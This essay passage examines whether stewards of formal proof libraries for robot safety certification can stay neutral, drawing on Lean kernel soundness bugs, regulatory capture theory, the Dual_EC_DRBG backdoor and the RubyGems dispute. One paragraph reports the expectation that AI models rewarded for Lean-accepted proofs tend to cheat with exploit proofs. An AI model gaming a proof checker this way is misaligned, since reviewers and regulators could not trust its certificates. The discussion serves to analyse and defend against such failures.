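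A foundation with many paying members looks neutral from outside, even when one company employs most of a project's committee. The Apache Software Foundation's *Vendor Neutrality*, a training guide, says no single employer should have majority control of a project's committee. A letter to Apache's members, also called *Vendor Neutrality*, describes projects that are "very obviously dominated by one company" and explains why such a limit is hard to enforce. The foundation can't stop a company from hiring committee members or tell a member to turn down a job. If it expelled the company's staff, it could damage their livelihoods and drive the company away. The letter suggests watching instead for conduct such as employees voting as a bloc or stalling contributions from a rival's staff.

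Some foundations deliberately tie voting power to employment. According to the Linux Foundation's *Cloud Foundry Foundation*, a company in that foundation gets more votes as it assigns more committers, the developers who can change the code. The rule rewards companies that do the work, but it also lets a company gain votes by hiring.

Even a foundation whose seats are spread across many employers may represent only one kind of interest. *Why do companies create and how do they succeed* (Yenişen Yavuz, Riehle and Mehrotra, 2024) studies foundations led by software vendors rather than by individual developers or organisations that use the software. Ten rival robot makers could run such a foundation without any of them controlling it, and all ten might prefer a lenient definition of collision. ANSI's traditional criterion would prevent this where a limit on seats per employer would not, because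 it groups people by interest. On a body that writes safety standards, no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats, so producers would get at most four of 12 seats however many companies they came from. For other standards, the criterion only prevents any one category from holding a majority.

The definitions differ most over a project whose single donor has no say in its decisions. Apache would have no objection, since nobody outside the project directs it. The project would fail O'Mahony's principle of independence because it relies on one source of money. Mathlib, with its donor-funded Initiative, comes close to this case, although it also has many unpaid contributors. O'Mahony's test detects the risk of losing control, whereas Apache's detects a loss that has already happened. Written rules can't settle whether a project is only at risk or has already lost control, because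 a steward may give way to a donor who has asked for nothing.

### Can a safety specification be neutral?

The difficulties discussed so far concern who runs a library. There is also an argument that no steward, however well organised, could make the content of a library of safety specifications neutral.

1. A safety certificate needs an exact specification, which has to state what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable.
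2. Reasonable people disagree about both, and neither logic nor measurement can settle every such disagreement.
3. Different answers benefit different parties.
4. Whoever writes the specification therefore favours some parties over others.
5. A steward that leaves the specification out also favours some parties over others.
6. So a steward cannot be neutral about the content of safety specifications.

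An invented example supports the second and third premises. Robot A travels at 20 km/h and injures one person per million kilometres. Robot B travels at 5 km/h and injures two people per million kilometres. In a million hours, A covers 20 million kilometres and causes 20 injuries, while B covers 5 million and causes 10. A would therefore pass a limit of 1.5 injuries per million kilometres but fail a limit of 15 injuries per million hours, and B would do the opposite.

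Both makers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the specification. A delivery company might prefer the rate per kilometre, because it has a fixed distance to cover. People who share a pavement with the robots all afternoon might care more about the rate per hour.

The fifth premise has a parallel in politics. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. If a library didn't define harm, buyers might fall back on whatever definition the largest maker already used. They also point out that a moderate view is a political position. A compromise between two injury limits would likewise be a choice that favours some parties over others.

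The third premise is true of only part of a library. No robot maker gains from how a sorted list or an average is defined. The argument applies to specifications and to some of the numbers in world models, but not to most of the mathematics beneath them.

It also depends on what "favours" means. John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* separates neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. As *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts, Rawls thought neutrality of effect impossible. The premises about who benefits concern effects, so they support only the narrower conclusion that a safety specification cannot affect everyone equally. A steward could still choose the rate per kilometre without wanting to help the maker of robot A, and by a procedure that treated both makers alike. Outsiders can't fully know a steward's aims, as Fisher and colleagues say of decision-makers in general, but they can inspect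 a procedure.

Neutrality does not have to be complete to be worth having. Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it comes in degrees. A library that requires each certificate to state its own injury limit is closer to neutral than one with a single built-in limit.

### Rival definitions side by side

A steward could avoid choosing between the two injury rates by including both under clear names, so that each certificate shows which rate it uses. The library could also include a theorem that, at constant speed, injuries per hour equal injuries per kilometre multiplied by speed in kilometres per hour. A regulator who preferred one rate could then use the theorem to translate a certificate that used the other.

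Fisher and colleagues discuss a similar remedy for AI systems, presenting every reasonable viewpoint, and its problems also apply to a verification library. Somebody has to decide which definitions are reasonable. Listing a weak definition beside a sound one may make the weak one seem more credible, and readers may face more versions than they can compare. For example, if a specification depends on four separate questions and the library offers three answers to each, users can assemble 81 different specifications.

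Rival versions also make a library harder to maintain. Rothgang's *Growing mathlib* describes Mathlib as a "monolithic library", because any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with another. Two versions of a basic definition make such combinations harder, since later theorems need either a proof for each version or a theorem connecting the two. Rothgang counts about 116,000 definitions in Mathlib. A steward could hardly keep rival versions of every definition in a library that size, but it could keep them for the few that users seriously dispute.

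ANSI's requirement to make a good-faith effort to harmonise conflicting standards doesn't apply to the two injury limits. ANSI counts two standards as conflicting only if following one would prevent somebody from properly following the other, and a safe enough robot could meet both limits.

A more serious objection is that regulators and buyers will treat one definition as the default. To compare two robots, a regulator needs certificates that use the same measure, and a purchase contract has to name one. Makers will then prove what their customers ask for. As more theorems use the popular definition, the other may fall out of use even though it remains in the library. The steward can encourage this through the names it chooses. If it calls one version "injury rate" and the other "injury rate per operating hour", many readers will assume the first is standard.

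It matters who chooses the default, though the objection is right that somebody still has to. A regulator that requires the rate per hour makes the choice in public, and the makers can challenge it. If no regulator acts, the largest buyer or maker may set the default, as the fifth premise predicts. Side-by-side definitions therefore reduce the steward's power over content, but they do not guarantee that this power will pass to a more accountable body. They also make a bad default easier to replace, because the library already contains the alternative.

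### The working definition

A usable definition of neutrality can't require a safety specification to affect everyone equally, since none does. It also shouldn't require many funders, because then every library with a single funder would fail by definition, whether or not that funder had distorted anything.

From here on, a steward is neutral if it meets three conditions:

- No single party can settle a disputed decision alone, whether through control rights, through the maintainers it employs or because the steward can't afford to refuse it.
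- All users get the library, its releases and its review process on the same terms.
- Where users reasonably disagree about a safety definition, the steward accepts rival versions under clear names and by the same rules, and gives public reasons if it recommends one.

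## What independent checking can replace, and what it cannot

A steward's neutrality would matter much less if users could check the whole library for themselves. A formal proof is meant to make trust in its author unnecessary, because anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check with different software. Even a steward that depended entirely on one company could not make a sound checker written by somebody else accept a false theorem. In *The State of Lean*, presented at a meeting of Lean users in January, de Moura (2026) listed among the system's features that proofs "can be exported and independently checked".

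The argument works well for the kernel, less well for definitions, and not at all for the numbers in a world model.

### Independent kernels

An independent checker is a second kernel, written by someone outside the official project to apply the same rules of logic. Lean exports the finished proof as plain data, together with every definition the proof uses, and the checker reads that file instead of the Lean source, where custom notation and tactics can do almost anything. The exported file contains no program that could run on the reader's machine, so a stranger's proof is much safer to handle in this form. The format is hard for people to read, though. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), a discussion among Lean users, James Hanson reports that one elementary fact about addition fills 572 lines.

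Two established checkers are nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, and Lean4Lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. Carneiro's paper *Lean4Lean* reports that his checker can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. Because Lean is a language for proofs as well as programs, Carneiro could also begin to prove the checker correct. That work is incomplete, but it has already exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel.

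In a June 2026 document, Lean's developers invite anyone to build a kernel and submit it to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs every checker on the same tests. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO announced the Arena in January 2026. It had five checkers in February and 36 by late November, written in more than a dozen programming languages. Each checker should accept 150 valid proofs and reject 97 invalid ones. Eleven got all 247 right, including two versions of the official kernel. However, the checkers are not all independent. According to the Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*, for example, nanobruijn began as a copy of nanoda.

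A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem in the file, but a user also needs to know that this is the theorem they asked for. The FRO wrote Comparator to check this. Suppose a city wants proof that a delivery robot can stop within 30 m. The city writes a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the robot's maker sends back a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator processes both files in a sandbox, which limits what they can do to the city's computer. It then confirms that every definition behind the theorem is the same in both files, that the proof uses only axioms the city permits, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. The city can also run nanoda on the proof.

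A maker that quietly redefined "stopping distance" in its own file would fail this comparison. But according to Lean's *Comparator*, the guarantee holds only if the city controls or trusts everything the challenge file imports. If those imports include the shared library, Comparator uses the steward's definitions without checking them.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.) Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and the command for listing axioms showed none. But the proof was bogus, because it exploited a fault in how the kernel checked one complicated kind of definition.

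Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem to the kernel and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later, according to de Moura's account, quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The corrected release is dated the same day.

Brossard (2026) reported in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a post to a software security mailing list, that the false proof had also passed nanoda. Nanoda did not have the same bug as Lean, but according to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, which someone had reported independently and nanoda's developers had only just fixed.

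Kumar had a commercial reason to look for such a fault. His company uses Candle, a proof checker he co-wrote, which has a formal proof of its own correctness. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, by two formal-methods specialists who sign as Max and Thomas, describes the Collatz file as part of the company's launch. They add that everyone who reviewed the file, as well as the AI model Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat.

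The FRO fixed several other kernel bugs that summer. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not affect Comparator users, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026. Two others, including the Collatz bug, did affect Comparator users unless they also ran an outside checker such as nanoda, according to the release notes of 10 August 2026. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to make Lean accept a false proof. The release notes of 21 August 2026 describe how nanoda handled each one.

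| Fault | Release with the fix | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking of a complicated kind of definition (the Collatz bug) | 28 July | Yes, through a separate bug |
| Reuse of the results of earlier comparisons | 21 August | No |
| Test for whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | Yes |
| Memory fault in the software that runs the kernel | 21 August | No |

An up-to-date copy of nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz proof, so only one fault in four was in both kernels. The FRO believes Lean4Lean does not have that fault. A second kernel is therefore a strong check, but a third is still worth running.

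Independent developers can easily repeat the official kernel's mistakes because they have no full written standard to work from. Breitner said in January that there was little to rely on beyond the official kernel. The lack of a standard also makes disagreements hard to settle. Lean4Lean currently rejects seven of the Arena's 150 valid proofs, and these rejections count as Lean4Lean's errors. As long as the official kernel remains the main reference, the FRO has a large say in what counts as a valid proof.

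Rocq, an older proof assistant, has also had soundness bugs. Carneiro recalls that periodic news of them was one reason Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel. People found more bugs in Rocq's kernel with AI help in early 2026. Brossard quotes de Moura's comment on the Collatz case: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether, within a year, somebody will publish an AI-written proof that passes Comparator and has a flaw that experienced Lean programmers need at least 48 hours to find. Max expects this to happen because AI companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained this way tend to cheat. Thomas, who works at the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs but bets that experts will catch the cheating sooner. Anyone can examine an exported proof with many different tools, and a trick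 that fools one tends to look odd in another.

A funder that wanted to corrupt the kernel would be unlikely to succeed, because it would have to alter public code and then produce a false proof that also passed the outside checkers its victims used. The attacks of 2026 came from outsiders, and according to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, all three of OpenAI's attacks required deliberately constructed input. A robot maker that badly wanted a certificate would have more reason to construct such input than the steward would.

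Neglect is a more realistic danger than sabotage. Many of the tools for checking Lean independently, including Comparator and the Arena, come from the FRO, which promised after the Collatz case to invest more in outside checkers. Those checkers also have to keep up with changes to Lean. When Lean's developers rewrote it for version 4, the checkers for version 3 stopped working. In February 2026 an ordinary update left Lean4Lean unable to handle some of the Arena's tests until it was updated. A steward that changes its kernel faster than volunteers can follow weakens the check on itself, even unintentionally.

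### Definitions that pass every checker

On the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof of it.

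Checking therefore helps catch a statement that claims too much, as long as somebody tries to prove it, but not one that claims too little. Suppose the author noticed the problem with zero and tried to add the condition a > 0, but typed a < 0 by mistake. No natural number is below zero, so the theorem would be trivially true, and every sound kernel would accept a short proof of it.

If a safety certificate relies on a definition of collision that is too strict, some maker will fail to get its certificate and complain. If the definition is too lenient, which is the more dangerous error, every maker gets a certificate and none has a reason to check the definition.

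People who hear only that a result "has a Lean proof" can miss an obvious mismatch between the paper and the code. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those 290, or one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard had the impression that some of the formal proofs were unfinished. Anyone who knows Lean could find these gaps by comparing the paper with the formal statement.

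A statement that rests on thousands of lines of definitions takes much longer to check. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in the AI-written library Tau Ceti. These include the definitions of all the sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

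Buzzard thinks that by far the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem claims that a list of groups is complete. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. A safety certificate, by contrast, is weak evidence that the library's braking rate is right, because a rate that is too high makes the proof easier.

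Buzzard trusts Mathlib's definitions because human experts have checked them carefully. That is a good reason, but it means trusting the maintainers and their review process, and independent checking was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

Users can reduce how much they have to trust the shared library. In the robot example, the city could write the stopping-distance formula and the braking rate into its own challenge file instead of importing them. Comparator would then check the maker's work against the city's version, and later changes to the shared library would not affect that version. This works for two lines of code, but a city that did the same for an entire traffic model would be writing its own library, and its certificates would no longer be comparable with other cities'.

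Letting the maker fill in the definitions would not help. Comparator allows a challenge to leave a definition blank, but its documentation warns that people can abuse this. If a challenge asks whether a conjecture is true or false, a solver can define the answer as the conjecture itself and prove in one step that the two agree. Every solution that fills in a definition therefore needs a further check, possibly by a person. Max and Thomas want Lean users to be as suspicious of new definitions as mathematicians are of new axioms, and they call for tools that limit how many definitions a reader has to take on trust.

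### Whether the model fits the world

A definition can also be exactly what its author intended and still not match reality. All 36 checkers in the Arena could accept a proof that a robot with a braking rate of 8 m/s² stops within 30 m, but only measurement can show whether the road is too wet for the robot to brake at that rate.

Lean's model of computer arithmetic is a small example. Computers store most decimals as approximations called floating-point numbers, which is why 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal exactly 0.3. Until August 2026, Lean could calculate with these numbers but had no logical description of them, so nobody could prove much about the results. The FRO then added a formal model. To check whether it matched the computer's actual behavior, the developers ran it on a standard collection of test cases and ran a related routine for reading decimals on more than five million others.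 Those tests are good evidence but not a proof, and every theorem about real calculations that relies on the model depends on them.

Arithmetic is unusually easy to test, because a computer can run millions of cases and the right answers are known. Many numbers in a world model are harder to test because they concern rare events. Suppose a library assumes that a robot's brakes fail at most once per million hours. If the true rate were p failures per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours would be about e^(−pn). To support the assumption at the usual 95 per cent level, the robots must run without a failure for long enough that this chance falls below 5 per cent when p is one in a million, which takes about 3 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would need about 300 days. The maker of the robots may be the only party that can collect such data, and a steward without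 its own fleet would have to trust the maker's number or pay somebody to test it.

A model can also leave out part of the system. Lean-zip, a file compression library, has proofs that decompression restores the original data. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a crash in the code that opens the archive and reads each file's stated size. The program allocated that much memory without checking whether the size was plausible. No theorem covered this code. The proofs about compression were correct, and a second kernel would have confirmed them.

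### Who can afford to recheck

For most libraries, rechecking the proofs takes so little computing that a small company, a journalist or a student could do it. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes of computing time and 9.9 GB of memory to check all of Mathlib, which a good laptop can manage, and the fastest checker in the Arena takes 63 seconds. The official kernel checks Amazon's proofs about its access-rule language Cedar in under two and a half minutes.

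An AI-written proof can be too large for a reviewer to check on their own computer. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its AI agents had written in 11 days. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib, which more than 700 people have built up since 2017, has about 2.5 million lines. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. The proof compiled there, but the machine belonged to the company whose agents had written the proof.

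Nobody has suggested that Anthropic interfered, but a regulator would still want to run the check on its own machine, because whoever controls the computer could in principle control what it displays. One independent body with a large enough computer could run the check for everyone, if the others trusted its report.

The check also has to be repeated after each soundness bug. Brossard notes that formal proof is part of the highest levels of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. If a product's certificate had relied on Lean, a careful authority would have rechecked the product's proofs four times in a month, because the FRO published releases with kernel fixes on 22 July, 28 July, 10 August and 21 August.

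Faster computers do little to help people read definitions. If an expert can audit 50 lines an hour, the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups would take 112 hours, or about three working weeks. Few organisations employ people who know both Lean and the subject, and those that do include the AI companies and the library's main funders.

### The control rights that remain

Independent checking limits what a maintainer can do with the right to approve changes. A maintainer who adds a false theorem to the library should expect checkers to reject it, whoever pays the maintainer's salary. But the maintainer can still change the standard braking rate from 4 to 8, and every checker will then accept certificates it would previously have rejected.

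Independent checking also somewhat weakens the power that comes with the right to publish releases. Users can keep an old version and use an outside kernel to check certificates against it after the steward stops maintaining it. But the steward still decides when a correction reaches everyone else, and if a regulator requires the current release, that decision carries as much power as before.

Checkers test proofs, so they cannot settle which copy of a library is official or who has the right to hold its name.

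Independent checking also doesn't change who has the right to appoint people and amend the rules, but it does change which appointments are worth controlling. A funder would gain little by choosing who maintains the kernel, because outsiders can test that work, and much more by choosing who reviews the definitions and sets the parameters.

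## How a library can be captured

If a funder filled those posts with people who kept settling disputed definitions in its favour, it would have captured the library. The idea of capture comes from the study of government regulation. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and shapes it mainly for its own benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have associated it with the phrase ever since.

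In Stigler's theory, capture can happen without bribery because a few producers with a lot at stake can organise, while many consumers with little at stake usually can't. ProMarket (2021) traces this point to the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a lenient definition of collision would save one robot maker $2 million and cost 1,000 other users of the library $5,000 each. The users would lose $5 million in total, far more than the maker would gain. But if hiring an expert to study the definition and argue against it costs $20,000, no single user has reason to pay. The maker could spend almost $2 million arguing for it and still gain.

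### Capture, influence and error

Stigler thought that researchers could infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost any rule benefits somebody. In the stopping-distance example, a standard braking rate of 8 m/s² helps the makers of fast robots, and a rate of 4 m/s² helps the makers of slower ones.

Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who claims capture to do three things. The first is to give an account of the public interest, stated so that evidence or argument could prove it wrong. The second is to show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards a special interest. The third is to prove that the special interest not only intended the shift but also did enough to cause a good part of it.

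A library is captured when its steward persistently makes decisions that serve one party's interest instead of the common interest of the library's users. This definition is slightly broader than Carpenter and Moss's because it doesn't require intent. A steward that always defers to a funder who has asked for nothing harms users as much as one that obeys orders. But anyone alleging capture must still show that the funder's position caused the decisions.

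Suppose the steward raises the standard braking rate from 4 to 8, as its largest funder wanted. The funder may have persuaded the maintainers with good test data, which is ordinary and often useful influence. A maintainer may have copied the number from the wrong table by mistake. Or all the users may run their robots in dry warehouses and genuinely agree on the higher rate. It would be capture if users had shown that the robots operate on wet pavements, but the steward kept the higher rate for fear of losing the funder and went on to settle other disputes the same way. The code would be identical in all four cases, so one has to tell them apart by how the steward answers objections, preferably over several decisions.

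Carpenter and Moss call regulatory capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would do better to abolish or completely replace it. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. A weakly captured library might have a few lenient definitions but still keep most of the dangerous robots off the road. A strongly captured library's certificates would give so much false confidence that a city would be safer ignoring them. Users should try to repair a library that is weakly captured, but stop using it if the capture is strong.

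### Six routes

A funder could divert a library through at least six kinds of decision without anyone having to write a false theorem.

The most visible way a funder can influence a library is by paying for work on some topics and not others. Suppose the funder's robots detect people with lasers, and it pays for two years of proofs about laser sensors. A rival whose robots use cameras can still earn a certificate, but it has to develop the camera part of the library at its own expense. The funder has no duty to help its rival, so this alone is not capture. It would become capture if the steward also neglected work on cameras that others offered.

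The choice of a default definition is easier to influence. A library might define "collision" as contact at more than 1 m/s and keep a stricter definition under a longer name. A robot that regularly nudges pedestrians at 0.9 m/s would have no collisions on its record, and most readers of its certificate would never learn that another definition existed.

Omissions are harder to notice than errors. If the world model contains adults who walk at a steady pace but no children who run, the library's theorems can all be true of that model. A critic has no faulty line to point to, and someone has to do the work of adding the children to the model.

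The order of review can steer a library toward its funder's priorities even if the maintainers judge each proposal fairly. Suppose 600 proposals are waiting and reviewers handle 30 a week, so a new proposal waits 20 weeks. If the funder's employees submit ten a week and reviewers always take those first, reviewers can handle only 20 others a week. A new proposal from an outsider then waits 30 weeks, while one from the funder's staff waits a few days.

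Capture through hiring is slower. A steward that recruits most of its reviewers from one carmaker may come to share that company's view of which risks are reasonable, even if nobody tells it to. James Kwak calls this cultural capture in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if the companies set out to change people's thinking for their own benefit and the public was worse off as a result.

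The last route is early news of a soundness bug. If the steward told its funder a week before everyone else, the funder could recheck its certificates in private and reassure its customers on the day its rivals heard of the problem. Stewards have a good reason to keep a bug quiet until they have a fix, and the funder may be the user best able to help. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug so quickly that a private warning would have given a funder little advantage. This is the only one of the six routes that involves a false theorem, and the funder benefits from learning of the fault early without having caused it.

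Capture can make a library's standards too strict as well as too lenient. Early writers on regulation mostly worried about rules that kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss think the more common complaint in recent decades is what they call corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules that bind them. The lenient definition of collision would be an example. A rule requiring each maker to support its brake-failure rate with 3 million hours of its own driving would keep newcomers out, because only a company with a large fleet could comply, though people who cared only about safety might propose the same rule.

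### Dual_EC_DRBG

Governments can capture technical standards too. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret into a long series of numbers that outsiders shouldn't be able to predict. Encryption software makes its keys from such numbers, so anyone who can predict them can read the encrypted messages.

The US standards institute, NIST, published Dual EC in June 2006 as one of several random number generators in a new standard. The design came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects the American government's communications and intercepts those of others. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen write in *Dual EC* (2015) that they know of no document published at the time that named the NSA as the source.

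Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is the set of solutions to a certain kind of equation. Mathematicians have a rule for adding such points, and sP means P added to itself s times. A computer can easily work out sP, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP. The generator holds a secret number s, and at each step it calculates

output = x(sQ)

next secret = x(sP)

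where x(…) is the first coordinate of a point. Anyone who sees the output can work back to the point sQ, but can't get from there to s.

Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can multiply the point sQ by d to get dsQ, which equals sP. The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret, and with it they can calculate every later output.

To see the trick with ordinary numbers, let Q be 5 and P be 15, so that d is 3, and let the secret s be 7. The output is 7 × 5 = 35. Someone who knows d can multiply 35 by 3 to get 105, which is also 7 × 15, without learning s. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find d by dividing 15 by 5. On the curve, d always exists, but in practice only someone who made one point from the other would know it.

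The real generator drops 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. They could not calculate d for the official points, so they replaced Q with a point of their own for which they knew d. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's internal state. They said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of putting in a back door on purpose, and they did not know how the official Q had been chosen.

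People inside the process had known more for years. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who was working on a related standard, where Q came from. According to the emails that Bernstein and colleagues reproduce, Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. An attacker needs that private key. Johnson added that the NSA had blocked a different way of generating Q and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly.

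NIST responded by adding an appendix on how users could generate their own points. But it recommended against doing so, and it certified Dual EC products only if they used the NSA's original points.

After the conference talk, Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* explained the weakness to a wider public. NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and kept Dual EC in the standard.

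Dual EC was slow, and experts disliked it, but the security company RSA had made it the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their products. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal that made Dual EC the default. That was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *NSA Spying*, RSA denied entering a secret contract to include a generator it knew to be flawed, and said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption. Several people told Menn that officials had misled RSA about the generator, so the company may have taken the money without knowing what it was for. In 2014, researchers replaced the generator's points in one version of BSAFE with their own and broke a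 connection in less than three seconds on a small computing cluster.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. According to Threatpost, NIST advised within days against using the algorithm and later removed it from the standard.

The outside review that followed, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), includes an individual report by Edward Felten of Princeton, who concluded that the NSA had very probably created a back door and that NIST had deferred to the agency instead of using its own judgement. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time. Its staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they believed there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. The review committee recommended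 that NIST hire more cryptographers and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice.

This case meets Carpenter and Moss's three conditions unusually well. Users of a random-number standard plainly want numbers that nobody can predict, NIST repeatedly decided against that interest, and the emails and leaked documents show the NSA's involvement. The proof is incomplete because d has never become public. Richard George, a former NSA official, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and was happy for others to choose different points, but that account is hard to reconcile with the certification rule. The capture was probably weak, since users could choose other generators in the standard. NIST depended on the NSA for expertise, which suggests that a steward with a secure income can still be captured if it can't judge what it is given.

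### Published numbers that nobody can check

Publishing a parameter does not always let others check that it is safe. NIST published P and Q, and anyone could confirm that both points were on the curve, but studying them could not reveal whether somebody knew d, the number that relates them.

A verification library could easily contain numbers that its users can't check. Suppose a company that funds the library contributes a formula for the risk of injury, with 50 coefficients calculated from its private accident records. Every user can read the coefficients and prove theorems about them, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it left out the worst accidents. A braking rate is safer in this respect because anyone with a robot and a wet road can test it.

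Felten suggested that NIST could have generated the points at random in a public ceremony. Likewise, a steward could refuse any number submitted without the data and method needed to reproduce it. That may not be enough if the contributor can keep trying until it gets a result it likes. In another NIST standard, the NSA supplied starting values that a fixed procedure turned into elliptic curves. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have tried about a million starting values and submitted one that produced a weak curve. Felten found no evidence that it did. A robot maker could similarly test its brakes on 20 surfaces and publish only the best result, with reproducible data, so the steward should specify the test before anyone runs it.

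### The RubyGems dispute

It is much less clear whether a sponsor captured RubyGems. RubyGems and Bundler install packages for the programming language Ruby, mostly from the website RubyGems.org. The nonprofit Ruby Central runs the website and paid some of the tools' maintainers. But *The RubyGems.org takeover* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports that Ruby Central's merger agreement with an earlier funder did not give it control of the tools.

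*RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026) describes how control of the code repositories changed hands, based on access logs. On 10 September 2025 a maintainer, Hiroshi Shibata, invited Ruby Central's open-source director, Marty Haught, to become an administrator of the repositories. Shibata also removed administrative rights from three others, including the lead maintainer, André Arko, and restored them six days later. On 18 September Ruby Central's board voted to remove Arko and a colleague from control, and Haught removed all access for four people. The report describes the extent of that removal as a mistake. Several maintainers resigned in protest.

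Ruby Central said it was protecting users against software supply chain attacks and described its control as temporary. More than six weeks after the first changes, Arko (2025) complained in *We want to move Ruby forward* that Ruby Central had reversed none of them.

Critics blamed a sponsor, the e-commerce company Shopify. Drapper, a former Shopify employee who relied partly on anonymous sources, alleged in *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover* that the company had threatened to withdraw its funding unless Ruby Central took over the repositories and kept Arko out. Ruby Central was short of money. Another sponsor had withdrawn $250,000, about 18 per cent of the year's $1.4 million budget. Freedom Dumlao, a board member, wrote that the board had faced a deadline to put controls in place or lose funding, but did not name a sponsor.

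Ruby Central's *Our Stewardship* denied that sponsors had directed the organization's actions or that funding had depended on those actions. Jean Boussier, who had recently left Shopify after friction with its chief executive, also doubted the allegation. Two former colleagues had assured Boussier that Shopify made no such threat.

The incident report supports Ruby Central on an important point of timing. It quotes a message of 26 August in which Haught was already planning to speed up Arko's removal, nine days before the conference meeting where, according to Drapper's source, the sponsors made their demand. Arko had just announced a tool that might one day replace RubyGems. He had also offered to provide on-call support in return for access to the website's download logs, and Ruby Central was worried because the logs contained personal data. The dated message is better evidence than the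 recollection of an anonymous source. However, schneems sits on Ruby Central's open-source committee, and a plan to part with Arko doesn't explain the funding deadline that Dumlao described.

On 17 October 2025, the team that develops the Ruby language took over the repositories, according to LWN's *Transition of RubyGems Repository Ownership*. Ruby Central kept the website and a share in governing the tools. The maintainers who had lost access started a rival service, gem.coop. In April 2026, Arko offered to settle in *Towards an Amicable Resolution with Ruby Central* (2026), noting that three audits had found no evidence of harm to the website. In July, Arko (2026) wrote that Ruby Central's lawyer had reported him to the FBI, although the organisation later told him it did not intend to pursue the matter.

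The public evidence does not establish capture. The complaint is more about who took the control rights than about any later code change that favoured Shopify, and the two sides contradict each other about what Shopify did. People also disagree about whether tighter control served users better than leaving the tools with their long-standing maintainers would have. Outsiders could not check the permissions at the time because GitHub, which hosts the code, shows them only to insiders. The detailed account of the logs appeared six months later.

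### Evidence of capture in a verification library

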